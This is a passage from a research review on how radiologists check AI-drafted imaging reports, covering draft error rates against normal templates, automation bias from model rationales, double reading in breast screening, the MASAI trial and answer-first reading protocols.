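A draft lists some abnormalities as present and others as absent, and doesn't mention the rest. When it wrongly lists one as absent, the radiologist at least has a statement to check. Huang and colleagues found 33 X-rays with an unexpected pneumothorax serious enough that the radiologist had contacted the patient's doctors. An automatic check of the drafts had flagged 24 of them. In nearly all of the other nine, the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax, although the radiologist had described one as small, suspected or uncertain.

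The man's draft doesn't mention the nodule, so the reader has no sentence about it to check, and the draft reads as smoothly as a complete one.

If an AI's draft report describes something as normal, that doesn't prove the model examined it. "The ribs are intact" may be in the draft mainly because most of the reports the model was trained on describe the ribs as intact. Some models that write CT reports produce nearly the same text for every patient.

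But a draft can also mention findings that people have missed. In Huang's study, an automatic check that ran in the background without alerting anyone flagged a large pneumothorax. A preliminary reading had missed it, and the emergency department had sent the patient home. The hospital called the patient back six hours later.

### Most CT drafts have more errors than a normal template

Radiologists often start a report from a normal template, a fixed text that describes a healthy patient, and change whatever doesn't fit. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) used such templates as a benchmark for AI drafts. Its program splits a draft and the original human report into individual findings, pairs those about the same thing, and counts the differences that matter clinically.

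If a scan shows N important abnormalities, a normal template misses all of them. A draft that correctly reports R of them and adds U unsupported ones makes

N − R + U

errors, so it beats the template only if R is larger than U. These are the results for four of the seven sets of images:

| Images | Significant errors per report, normal template | Significant errors per report, best model |
|---|---|---|
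| IU-Xray (mostly normal chest X-rays) | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| MIMIC-CXR (emergency and inpatient chest X-rays) | 2.53 | 2.08 |
| CT-RATE (chest CT) | 2.11 | 1.67 |
| Merlin-CT (abdominal CT) | 5.34 | about the same |

Most models did much worse than the best one. Corbière and colleagues tested 13 CT models in 41 combinations of model and dataset. In 38 of these, the drafts had significantly more errors than the template, with up to 3.2 more per report. The CT models conveyed at most 38% of the important findings and added between 0.4 and 3.2 unsupported ones per report. Chest X-ray models did better but beat the template in only 6 of 30 combinations.

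Some of the unsupported statements were evidently ones the models tend to write whatever the image shows. One model, CT-CHAT, reported atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) in 57% of the patients whose human report mentioned it and in 49% of those whose report did not. Another model, Merlin, reported a past hysterectomy in 84% of abdominal scans, and in 86% of those where the human report described a prostate. A radiologist will notice a hysterectomy reported in a man, but a false report of atelectasis is harder to catch because the condition is plausible in almost any patient.

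RadMatch treats the human report as the truth, so it counts a real abnormality against the draft if the radiologist left it out. Such omissions probably don't explain the result, because on two of the CT datasets even the most favourable model would have tied with the template only if 43 to 69% of its unsupported statements were not errors. Grading drafts without a human report for comparison is still difficult. *RadRef*, from November, attempts it. It ranked a human report and an AI report on the same X-ray in the same order as radiologists did for 63% of the X-rays, or 68.5% in its better configuration, compared with 50% for guessing.

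A draft with more errors than the template could lead to a better final report, because some errors are easier to catch. Suppose a scan shows five important abnormalities. The template reports none of them, so it has five errors. The draft reports one and adds two that aren't there, so it has six. If the radiologist catches 90% of the omissions and 95% of the false findings, an average of 0.5 errors remain with either text. But if reading the draft lowers the catch rate for omissions to 80%, an average of 0.9 errors remain with the draft.

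A template may be safer in this respect because the radiologist knows that no person or AI looked at the scan before writing it. The two catch rates in this example matter more than the number of errors in the draft, but nobody has measured them.

### Chest X-ray drafts are closer to human reports

AI-drafted chest X-ray reports look much better when radiologists judge whether they would accept them. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes a study in which Hwang and colleagues in Seoul asked seven thoracic radiologists to assess a commercial model's drafts directly, without a reference report. The seven found 88.4% of the AI reports and 89.2% of the radiologist-written reports acceptable, according to ReachMD, though the AI did less well under a stricter standard.

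The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large chest X-ray study that also counted errors. The study's reviewers found false positives in 11.3% of AI reports and 9.7% of human ones, and false negatives in 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively. The AI was only slightly worse than radiologists, but the reviewers thought that more than one in six reports of either kind missed a finding.

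The quality of AI-written reports depends heavily on which model a hospital buys. Eun Kyoung Hong, a thoracic radiologist, compared four models and found that the share of acceptable reports ranged from 28% to 67%, and the share with hallucinations from 5% to 55%. In RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, she estimates from published studies that 15 to 20% of generated reports contain an unsupported statement. One of her examples is a made-up comparison with an earlier X-ray, which the radiologist has to check against the patient's record instead of the image.

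AI drafts for more complex scans are further behind human reports. In *MRI2Rep* (2026), two radiologists judged reports on liver MRI scans without knowing which ones the AI had written. One accepted 75% of the AI reports and 95% of the human ones, and the other accepted 70% and 100%. In one case, the AI mistook changes left by earlier treatment for two active tumours.

### Faster reports, uncounted errors

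Huang's study is the largest test of AI drafts in real care. The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using AI drafts with an equal number that the same radiologists had reported before they began using them. The average time per report fell by 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. A comparison group of radiologists who never used the drafts did not get faster over the same period.

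Before signing a typical chest report, the radiologists added, removed or replaced a number of words equal to 31% of the draft's word count. For other parts of the body, the figure was 63%. Many of these changes may have been stylistic, so the percentages don't measure how many errors the radiologists corrected.

To check quality, Huang and colleagues had other radiologists review 800 of the reports, half of them written with a draft, without telling them which. The reviewers found no significant difference in accuracy, or in how often reports omitted something or included something extraneous. The researchers also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists attach to finished reports. There were 16 before the drafts and 17 with them.

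Neither check measured the catch rate, because nobody counted the errors in the drafts. The review could also easily have missed a harmful drop in that rate. Suppose reviewers would find serious fault with 10% of reports written without a draft. With 400 reports in each group, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%. (This is a rough estimate, since the reviewers used a four-point scale.) But if one draft in ten had a serious error, and radiologists caught only 50% of these errors instead of 90%, the share of faulty final reports would rise by only four percentage points.

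The addenda are even weaker evidence. Counts of 16 and 17 are compatible with anything from about half as many corrections with drafts as without to about twice as many, and they include only errors that somebody later noticed. The study was also not randomised, so radiologists chose when to open the template containing the draft, and they may have done so more often for easy X-rays.

Hong led two studies of AI-drafted reports in 2025. In the first, five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays without drafts and then again with them. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* reports that average reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. On a subset of 258 X-rays, sensitivity rose from 84.3% to 90.8% for a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs) and from 77.7% to 87.4% for abnormalities of the pleura (the lining around the lungs). The session with drafts always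 came second, so practice may explain part of both gains. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* notes that the corresponding author worked for the model's developer.

As with CAD, an average like this can hide a loss on the abnormalities that the drafts omitted. Suppose the drafts mentioned 85% of the pleural abnormalities, and the radiologists' sensitivity for those rose from 77.7% to 97%. An overall sensitivity of 87.4% would then mean that they found only 33% of the abnormalities that the drafts omitted, less than half as many as before. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published averages would look the same if it had, and the catch rate for omissions was not reported.

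In one example from the study, a draft's wording spread to most of the radiologists' reports. Three of the five radiologists had described a nodule on an X-ray. The draft called the abnormality "scattered pulmonary granulomatous calcifications", which usually means harmless scars from an old infection. With the draft, only one radiologist still mentioned a nodule, and the other four used the draft's term. The reports now agreed more with each other, but this was an improvement only if the draft was right. If it was wrong, a finding that might have needed follow-up was reported as one that didn't.

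Hong's second study tracked how five radiologists' use of drafts from a research model changed as they read 756 chest X-rays. By the end, their reading time had fallen from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts they approved unchanged had risen from 54.6% to 60.2%, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. They approved 68.9% of the drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones.

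Radiologists may have approved more drafts because they stopped making needless changes to sound ones, or because they began to let errors through. We would need separate approval rates for sound and faulty drafts to tell these explanations apart, and the study did not provide them. Hong and colleagues caution that growing comfort with the drafts did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports, and they call for research on whether long exposure changes what radiologists will accept.

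### A pilot with planted errors

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) came closest to measuring a catch rate, because the researchers knew where the errors were. They had GPT-4 draft reports for 20 chest CTs from the original human reports and plant one to three errors, including false findings and omissions, in half of the drafts. Three readers, one qualified radiologist and two trainees, edited a draft for half of the scans and a normal template for the rest. The median time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft. An experienced radiologist then found an average of 0.27 significant errors per report in those that began as drafts and 0.38 in those that began with the template, a difference that could be due to chance.

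The researchers did not report how many of the planted errors the readers caught, either overall or separately for omissions and unsupported statements. Any estimate would have been imprecise anyway, because the readers saw a faulty draft only about 15 times. If each draft had two errors on average, there were about 30 errors to catch, and a catch rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. The margin for omissions alone would be wider.

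The average also favours the drafts. Half of them contained the findings from the original report with no planted errors, which is close to handing the reader the answers. Readers should have done much better on those scans than with a blank template, and that could hide worse performance on the faulty drafts. The researchers compared the faulty drafts with the template separately and found no significant difference, but with so few readings only a very large one would have shown up. (Four of the seven researchers, including the senior one, had ties to a company that develops radiology AI.)

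The pilot's highlighting may also matter in practice. The software highlighted every passage that described an abnormality, whether or not it was correct, which makes unsupported findings easy to locate. When the draft omitted an abnormality, however, the relevant line kept the template's wording for a normal finding and had no highlight, so readers had less reason to stop there.

### Where the saved time comes from

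Other studies have found much larger time savings. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, the median time to report a chest X-ray fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds with AI drafts, and to 12 seconds when the X-ray was normal. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), the average time for a CT fell from 26 minutes to 13.

A draft can save radiologists time on dictating and typing without making them less careful. But they may also spend less time looking at the image, and these figures don't separate the two. Twelve seconds is plausible, since Reed's radiologists spent 8 to 10 seconds on a normal chest X-ray when they expected few abnormal ones, but it leaves little time to read the draft as well. An eye tracker could separate the two by recording how long radiologists look at the image and how long they look at the text.

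Asking radiologists whether they missed anything is less useful. Those who tested NV-Reason-CT gave low ratings to the statement that the AI had identified a relevant finding they had initially missed, explaining that they had reviewed the scans carefully and had not missed anything. But radiologists don't know they have missed a finding unless the draft mentions it or someone else points it out. The developers acknowledge that accuracy and safety need a separate evaluation.

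### Proofreading without the image

Researchers have measured how often people catch errors in radiology reports, but mostly in tests where people saw only the text. In 2024, Roman Gertz and colleagues in Cologne planted 150 errors in 100 reports and mixed those reports with 100 others. According to RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, two senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors on average, four less senior ones caught 80.0%, and GPT-4 caught 82.7%.

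Later studies have found lower rates. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026), 12 radiologists in China proofread 100 reports with 64 planted errors. The four most senior caught 81% of the errors on average, the next four 68%, and the four trainees 45%. The study also cites a test on head CT reports in which human readers caught 33 to 69% of factual errors.

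The four senior radiologists in the Chinese study caught 75% of omissions, not far below the 88% they caught of mistakes such as "right" for "left", but "omission" there meant something a careful reader can find in the text. Some omissions were missing words, such as "fracture" where the report should say "no fracture", and others were abnormalities that one part of the report described and the conclusion left out. Such errors make the text contradict itself or leave the conclusion incomplete. A draft that never mentions the man's nodule can be consistent throughout, so a reader needs the X-ray to find the error.

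Proofreaders also disagree about which errors matter. To test their program, Corbière and colleagues had radiologists compare 300 altered CT reports with the originals. Every planted error was meant to be clinically significant, but the radiologists gave that rating to only 29% of the errors they logged. They also agreed less about which errors were significant than about which ones existed. A hospital therefore has to decide which errors count as serious before it can measure what share of them its proofreaders catch.

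A second AI used to check a report may be worse at noticing omissions than additions or alterations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight ways of setting up a model to check notes on medical consultations against a full transcript. Shown a sound note and a faulty version of it, the model scored the faulty one lower 79 to 94% of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63% of the time when something had been removed. Guessing would give 50%.

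Rewording the instructions did not fix this. The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but it still flagged at most 37% of the notes that had an omission. An image is harder to turn into a list of facts than a transcript, so this method may work less well for X-rays.

### When the AI gives reasons

Some systems also explain their conclusions, which might help readers judge whether the AI is right. Song and colleagues in Seoul tested this with 10 readers and 100 chest cases that included X-rays, CT, MRI and PET scans. The readers saw a language model's suggested diagnosis and the model's rationale for it. In one arrangement, GPT-5 received a radiologist's written description of the images and was right 76% of the time. In the other, the older GPT-4o received the actual images and was right 27% of the time.

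Better rationales made readers more likely to accept a suggestion, whether it was right or wrong. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that a better rationale multiplied the odds of rejecting a correct suggestion by 0.79 and the odds of accepting an incorrect one by 1.71. For example, if a reader would otherwise reject 20% of correct suggestions and accept 40% of incorrect ones, better rationales would change those rates to 16% and 53%.

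On those assumptions, the better rationale prevents three to four mistakes per 100 correct suggestions and causes about 13 per 100 incorrect ones, so it would do more good than harm only if the AI were right at least 79% of the time. This calculation somewhat overstates the harm, because a reader who rejects a wrong suggestion may still choose another wrong diagnosis.

In one of Song's cases, a woman had a tumour in the front of her chest wall. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, a man with diabetes had mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection. Three of the five readers got it wrong at first, but all five gave the right diagnosis after seeing the model's well-argued suggestion.

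According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the worry that fluent language increases automation bias is plausible but has not been directly tested. Song's result supports it, but the study did not test the same wrong diagnosis with both a good and a poor rationale. A model may write its most convincing wrong rationales when the wrong diagnosis fits the images, and readers would be more likely to choose that diagnosis even without the rationale.

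Readers with more expertise had about half the odds of accepting an incorrect suggestion (odds ratio 0.54), and more confident readers had slightly lower odds (0.80). This fits the earlier results for false marks, where experienced radiologists were harder to mislead.

A larger experiment from 2023 tested whether explanations help people notice that a model is biased. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave hospital clinicians nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and asked for the likely cause. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations were images meant to show which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

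University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the clinicians were right about 73% of the time on their own. Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* reports that a sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. A systematically biased model lowered it significantly, even when the clinicians could see the explanations. Jabbour attributes the failure to the need for clinicians to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Most participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners or physician assistants, not radiologists, so they may have had more trouble than a radiologist would in recognising that a model had relied on the wrong part of an X-ray.

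*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) tested two types of AI explanation on 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, who each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Local explanations pointed to an area of the image, and global ones showed similar images from earlier cases (Health Imaging, *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*). The type of explanation affected the physicians' accuracy and their trust in the AI, even when they weren't aware of it. A hospital therefore can't choose between the two just by asking its radiologists which they find more helpful.

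The same is true of written reasoning. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, in which radiologists were most accurate when the model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, which is how doctors usually present uncertainty to each other, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This result is more encouraging than Song's because it suggests that some kinds of reasoning help readers tell good advice from bad. Results across medicine are mixed. Of 13 studies reviewed in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, five found that explanations improved clinicians' performance with AI, six found no effect and two found that explanations made it worse.

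All of these experiments concern explanations for something in the AI's output. If the draft report on the man's X-ray gives a reason for listing fluid at the bottom of the right lung, the radiologist can compare that reason with the image. But the draft gives no reason for leaving out the nodule, because the model produced no text about it.

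## When does a second reader catch what the first missed?

Another radiologist who looked at the man's X-ray without reading the draft might find the nodule behind his collarbone. Having two people interpret the same image is called double reading. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) quotes a 1947 recommendation that at least two people independently read every film in mass screening for tuberculosis. Many European countries now use double reading for screening mammograms.

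The benefit of double reading depends on whether the second radiologist knows what the first one decided (unblinded reading) or does not (blinded reading), and on how the screening programme combines the two decisions. *Double reading in breast cancer screening* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2020) therefore sorts the evidence by type of double reading.

### What happens when two readers disagree

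The simplest rule is to recall a woman for more tests if either reader wants to. The programme then misses a cancer only if both readers miss it, but it also recalls women because of either reader's false alarms. Other programmes have the readers discuss the case until they reach a consensus, or ask a third reader to decide (arbitration). The third reader usually knows what the other two disagreed about. In a variant called pseudo-arbitration, the third reader judges the image without knowing this, and the majority decides.

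The UK's *Arbitration guidance* says that an arbitrator can increase specificity but not sensitivity. Arbitrators see only cases that a reader has flagged, so they can confirm a cancer or wrongly dismiss it, but they never see one that both readers missed.

Two large studies show what the rules do in practice. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, examined a Dutch programme that recalled women if either reader wanted to. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used data on 1.1 million women in England, where a third reader or a group settled disagreements. The English figures here are for the women whose second reader was blinded:

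| Per 1,000 women | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, first reader alone | 30 | 6.2 |
| Netherlands, recall if either reader says so | 36 | 7.0 |
| England, first reader alone | 51 | 8.0 |
| England, two readers and arbitration | 40 | 8.8 |

In the Netherlands, the second reader added six recalls per 1,000 women. About 13% of the women in those added recalls had cancer, compared with 21% of the women the first reader recalled. In England, two readers with arbitration found more cancers and recalled fewer women than the first reader alone. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of arbitration because, if an arbitrator overruled a reader who was right, nobody did a biopsy and the cancer wasn't counted as one the reader had found.

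The cancers that only a second reader finds also tend to be less dangerous. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2018) found that second readers alone detected 627 of 7,055 cancers in the English data, or 8.9%. These were smaller and lower in grade than the rest, and more of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Finding them early may save some women's lives, but it may also lead to treatment for cancers that would never have caused harm.

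Outside screening, the benefit of double reading is less clear. Geijer and Geijer collected 46 studies, in which 0.4% to 22% of examinations had a significant discrepancy. In one study of CT after abdominal injuries, the second reader disagreed with 30% of the reports, but the patient's care changed in only 2.3% of cases. Specialists in the relevant part of the body changed the most reports, although the specialist's reading was often also the standard for who was right. Double reading also takes time. At some institutions, reading a third of all examinations twice took an estimated 20 to 25% of all working hours. Geijer and Geijer therefore suggest keeping it for high-risk types of examination.

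One study in their review compared single and double reading on the same 100 chest X-rays, some of which showed lung cancer. Single readers had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 92%. Two independent readers reached 46% and 87%, and two readers who read the images together and agreed on an answer reached 37% and 92%. In all three cases d′, a measure of how well readers distinguish cancer from its absence, was about 1. The independent pair found more cancers mainly because they were more willing to report cancer, and most of that gain disappeared when the readers had to agree.

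### Why two readers miss the same cancers

If two readers each miss 20% of cancers and their misses are independent, both will miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. In practice, a cancer that one reader misses is more likely than average to escape the other. If each reader misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m(1 − m).

With m at 20% and r at 0.5, both readers miss 4% + 8%, or 12%, of the cancers. The second reader then catches only 40% of the cancers that the first missed, instead of the 80% expected if their misses were uncorrelated.

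Several studies in Geijer and Geijer give the sensitivity of one reader and of two, which is enough to estimate the correlation. The estimates assume that the pair gets credit for anything either reader reported:

| What the readers looked for | One reader misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer on MRI | 20% | 9% | 4% | 0.31 |
| Lung cancer on chest X-rays | 67% | 54% | 45% | 0.41 |
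| Lung nodules on CT (Wormanns, 2004) | 46% | 33% | 21% | 0.48 |
| Lung nodules on CT (Rubin, 2005) | 50% | 37% | 25% | 0.48 |

The readers in these studies worked separately, so copying does not explain why they missed the same abnormalities. The main reason is probably that some abnormalities are harder to see than others. Suppose one cancer in three is hard to see, and each reader misses 60% of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each reader then misses 20% of all cancers. Even if they judge every image independently, both miss 36% of the hard ones, which is 12% of all cancers, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5.

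Shared training and shared instructions can have the same effect. Two radiologists asked to look for lung nodules will often both miss a breast mass, as most readers in Williams's experiment did. A second reader should therefore help more if they have different strengths or a different task. Adding more readers of the same kind brings diminishing returns. In another CT study, one reader found 64% of nodules, two found 79% and three found 87%.

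In figures that Cooper and colleagues published from real screening, blinded second readers found 27% of the cancers that first readers had missed. Among 382,490 women, 4,123 had a cancer that either screening found or doctors diagnosed within the next three years. First readers missed 1,057 of these cancers, and second readers found 289 of those.

That underrates the second readers, because many of the other 768 cancers were probably not visible at the time. An interval cancer is one that appears after a normal screening result and before the next screening round. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%). If the same share of the 768 English cancers was visible, first readers missed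 about 528 visible cancers in total, and second readers caught 55% of them. The correlation between their misses would then be about 0.48, close to the figure for nodules on CT.

The true catch rate could be somewhat higher than 55%, because hindsight makes old signs of cancer look more obvious, and because second readers may have flagged some of the 768 cancers before an arbitrator dismissed them.

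### When the second reader can see the first answer

In England, second readers who could see the first reader's decision were more likely to agree with a recall. Cooper and colleagues estimated that, at a woman's first screening, they agreed 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for second readers who could not see it. Many centres skip arbitration when both readers want to recall a woman, so some false alarms that an arbitrator would have stopped go through. Of the women recalled, 20.6% had cancer when the second reader could see the first decision, compared with 22.1% when they could not.

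The centres chose whether to blind their readers, so other differences between them may explain part of this. First readers had no earlier decision to copy, yet they also recalled slightly fewer women at centres where the second reader was blinded.

For someone checking an AI draft, it matters more whether the second reader also copies the first reader's misses. The English data show no sign of this. Among women the first reader had cleared, second readers found about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 whether or not they could see the first reader's decision.

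By contrast, in a Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues describe, sensitivity was higher with blinded second reading (83.1%) than with unblinded (75.5%). Blinded reading also had fewer interval cancers (1.5 per 1,000 women, compared with 2.1), but about four more recalls per 1,000. The programme switched between the two methods every month, so differences between centres are unlikely to explain these results.

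This programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, so a second reader who agreed with a recall did not change the outcome. If seeing the first decision lowered the number of recalls, it was probably because second readers became less willing to recall women whom the first reader had cleared.

The two countries may have got different results because their rules differ. An English reader who contradicts a colleague only sends the case to someone else for a decision, while a Dutch reader in this study sent the woman for tests. A radiologist who adds a nodule to an AI's draft is like the Dutch reader, because nobody else has to agree before the report goes out.

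CT studies also suggest that second readers find less when they have seen the first report. In a meta-analysis that Geijer and Geijer cite, the rate of major discrepancies was 2.0% when the second radiologist knew the original report and 12.1% when they did not. But only five studies were blinded, and those may have used harder cases or a looser definition of "major", so blinding probably accounts for only part of the difference.

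### When AI takes over part of the second reading

An AI could be a useful second reader if it misses different cancers from the ones radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* gives some evidence from Norway that it does. The software, Transpara, scores each mammogram from 1 to 10 and is designed to give a 10 to about a tenth of women. About 45% of the women who later had an interval cancer had scored 10 at screening. But the great majority of women who score 10 do not have cancer, so a radiologist still has to find any cancer on the image and decide whether to recall the woman.

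The largest test of this software is the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe exactly what the radiologists saw:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first look | The mammogram alone | The mammogram and its AI score |
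| After the first look | Nothing more | AI marks on suspicious spots, if the score was 8 to 10 |
| Number of radiologists | Two | One for scores 1 to 9, two for a score of 10 |
| What the second radiologist knew | The first one's assessment | The first one's assessment and the AI's output |

The radiologists also had instructions to recall the 1% of women with the highest AI scores unless the AI was obviously wrong. Radiologists in both groups could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting.

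With AI, the radiologists did 44% less reading, and screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. In the final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (82 and 93 cases, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

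The trial shows that this way of using AI is a good substitute for standard Swedish double reading. It ruled out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, as the researchers had set out to do. It is less certain whether using AI this way prevents interval cancers. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate with double reading was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

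The rise in sensitivity may also overstate the benefit to women. For every 1,000 women, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers, but only 0.2 fewer appeared in the next two years (interval cancers). The other 1.2 might have been found at a later screening, in which case AI helped find them earlier, or they might never have caused harm. Sensitivity rises either way, because it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The European panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. If the panel is right, women screened with AI should have fewer cancers than the others at their next screening.

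Sweden's standard double reading is also unblinded, so the trial did not compare the AI with blinded double reading, which did better in the Dutch study. The trial tested the score, the marks, the sorting and the recall instruction together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Roughly nine in ten women had a single radiologist, who could see from the start that the AI had not given the woman its top score. Some of these radiologists may have missed cancers that they would have found without the score, as happened when AI marks were missing in Taib's experiment. If so, the gains elsewhere were large enough to make up for those misses.

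*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish trial with about 55,000 women, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This prevented the AI from influencing the first two readings, but the people in the discussion still had to judge its flags, and they acted on them much less often than on flags from a single radiologist.

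### Is approving a draft a form of double reading?

A radiologist who approves an AI's draft is looking at an image that another reader has already interpreted. The closest equivalent is an unblinded second reading, where the radiologist knows whether a colleague decided to recall a woman. The draft reveals more than this decision, because it describes the whole image, and the radiologist can leave its sentences unchanged.

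There is also no rule for what happens when a radiologist disagrees with a draft. In a screening programme, a cancer that either reader flags is at least discussed, but when a radiologist deletes a correct finding from a draft, nobody else considers it.

Suppose the AI and the radiologist would each miss 20 of 100 findings working alone, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5. They would both miss the same 12 findings, and each would find 8 that the other misses. If the radiologist searches the image as thoroughly as they would without the AI's draft, and also accepts everything the AI gets right, the final reports will miss only those 12. If the radiologist approves every draft unchanged, the reports will miss the AI's 20, and if they search thoroughly but ignore the AI, the reports will miss their own 20. To get the benefit of two readers, the radiologist has to judge the image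 independently and be willing to change their mind.

### Answering before or after seeing the AI

One way to protect independence is to hide the AI's answer until the person has given their own. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists and 40 X-rays of dogs. The radiologists checked each image for 33 findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight had to answer first, and could then look at the AI's answers and revise their own. The researchers treated the majority opinion of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the truth.

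| | AI alone | AI visible from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Findings missed | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| False alarms | 6% | 8% | 9% |

Answering first made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI. When it flagged a finding, 65% of their final answers agreed, compared with 71% for those who saw the flag from the start. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who answered first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% versus 62%) and slightly less often when it was right (94% versus 96%). The AI was usually right, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. With so few people, any of these small differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

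The radiologists who answered first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, including only about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. Judging by the accuracy figures, the AI was right in about two thirds of those disagreements. In the example above, a radiologist who accepted only 5% of the AI's useful corrections would still miss 19.6 findings out of 100, almost as many as one who never saw the draft.

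Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reconsidering a finished judgement takes effort. The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output also rated it useful less often, for 17% of the images, compared with 36% among those who saw it from the start.

Answering first did not take longer on average, with both groups spending about 190 seconds per image. This suggests that independent reading may not cancel out the time an AI saves, but times varied so much between people that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Everyone also had to work through the same list of 33 findings. With a written draft, a radiologist who reads the image first would have to note their findings before opening the draft, and the experiment did not measure how long that takes.

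Other experiments on order have had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite three with non-experts. Answering first reduced reliance on wrong advice in one, slightly improved predictions in another and made no detectable difference in the third. In Pesapane's 2026 experiment, radiologists who judged the mammogram first still switched to the AI's wrong category about a third of the time, far more often than the veterinary radiologists changed anything. The AI's category was only one step away on a scale of suspicion, and moving one step is probably easier than admitting to having overlooked a finding.

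Neither experiment had an arbitrator. The person who gave the first answer also decided whether the AI was right to disagree, and so had a reason to defend that answer. A hospital could send disagreements to another radiologist, as screening programmes do. In the English data, blinded readers disagreed on 3.6% of women, few enough for a third reader to handle. The veterinary radiologists disagreed with the AI on roughly four findings per X-ray. The researchers had chosen difficult images, but a hospital that compares whole reports would still need to decide which disagreements deserve a third opinion.

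## Do checklists, fixed search patterns and eye-tracking feedback reduce misses?

A second reader takes time that many hospitals don't have, so researchers have also looked for ways to help a single reader miss less. The radiologist checking the man's X-ray could work through a checklist, search the image in a fixed order, or get feedback from an eye tracker. A checklist or a fixed order should mainly prevent search errors, where the radiologist never looks at the finding, but neither is much use for a nodule that the radiologist has looked at for two seconds and dismissed.

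### Checklists

A checklist might also help readers notice things they weren't looking for. Kevin Berbaum's group hoped it would. The group studied satisfaction of search, the tendency to miss a second abnormality after finding a first. In one experiment, radiologists said aloud where they were looking as they searched chest X-rays, and the tendency unexpectedly disappeared. The researchers suspected that each radiologist had made up an informal checklist to have something to say.

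In *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006) gave 20 radiologists a written checklist. The radiologists read 57 chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without. About half of the X-rays also showed some other abnormality. The added nodule did not measurably reduce the radiologists' accuracy on the other abnormalities, but that accuracy was poor with or without it. The area under the ROC curve was 0.68 with the checklist, compared with 0.75 for a different group of radiologists who had described their search aloud.

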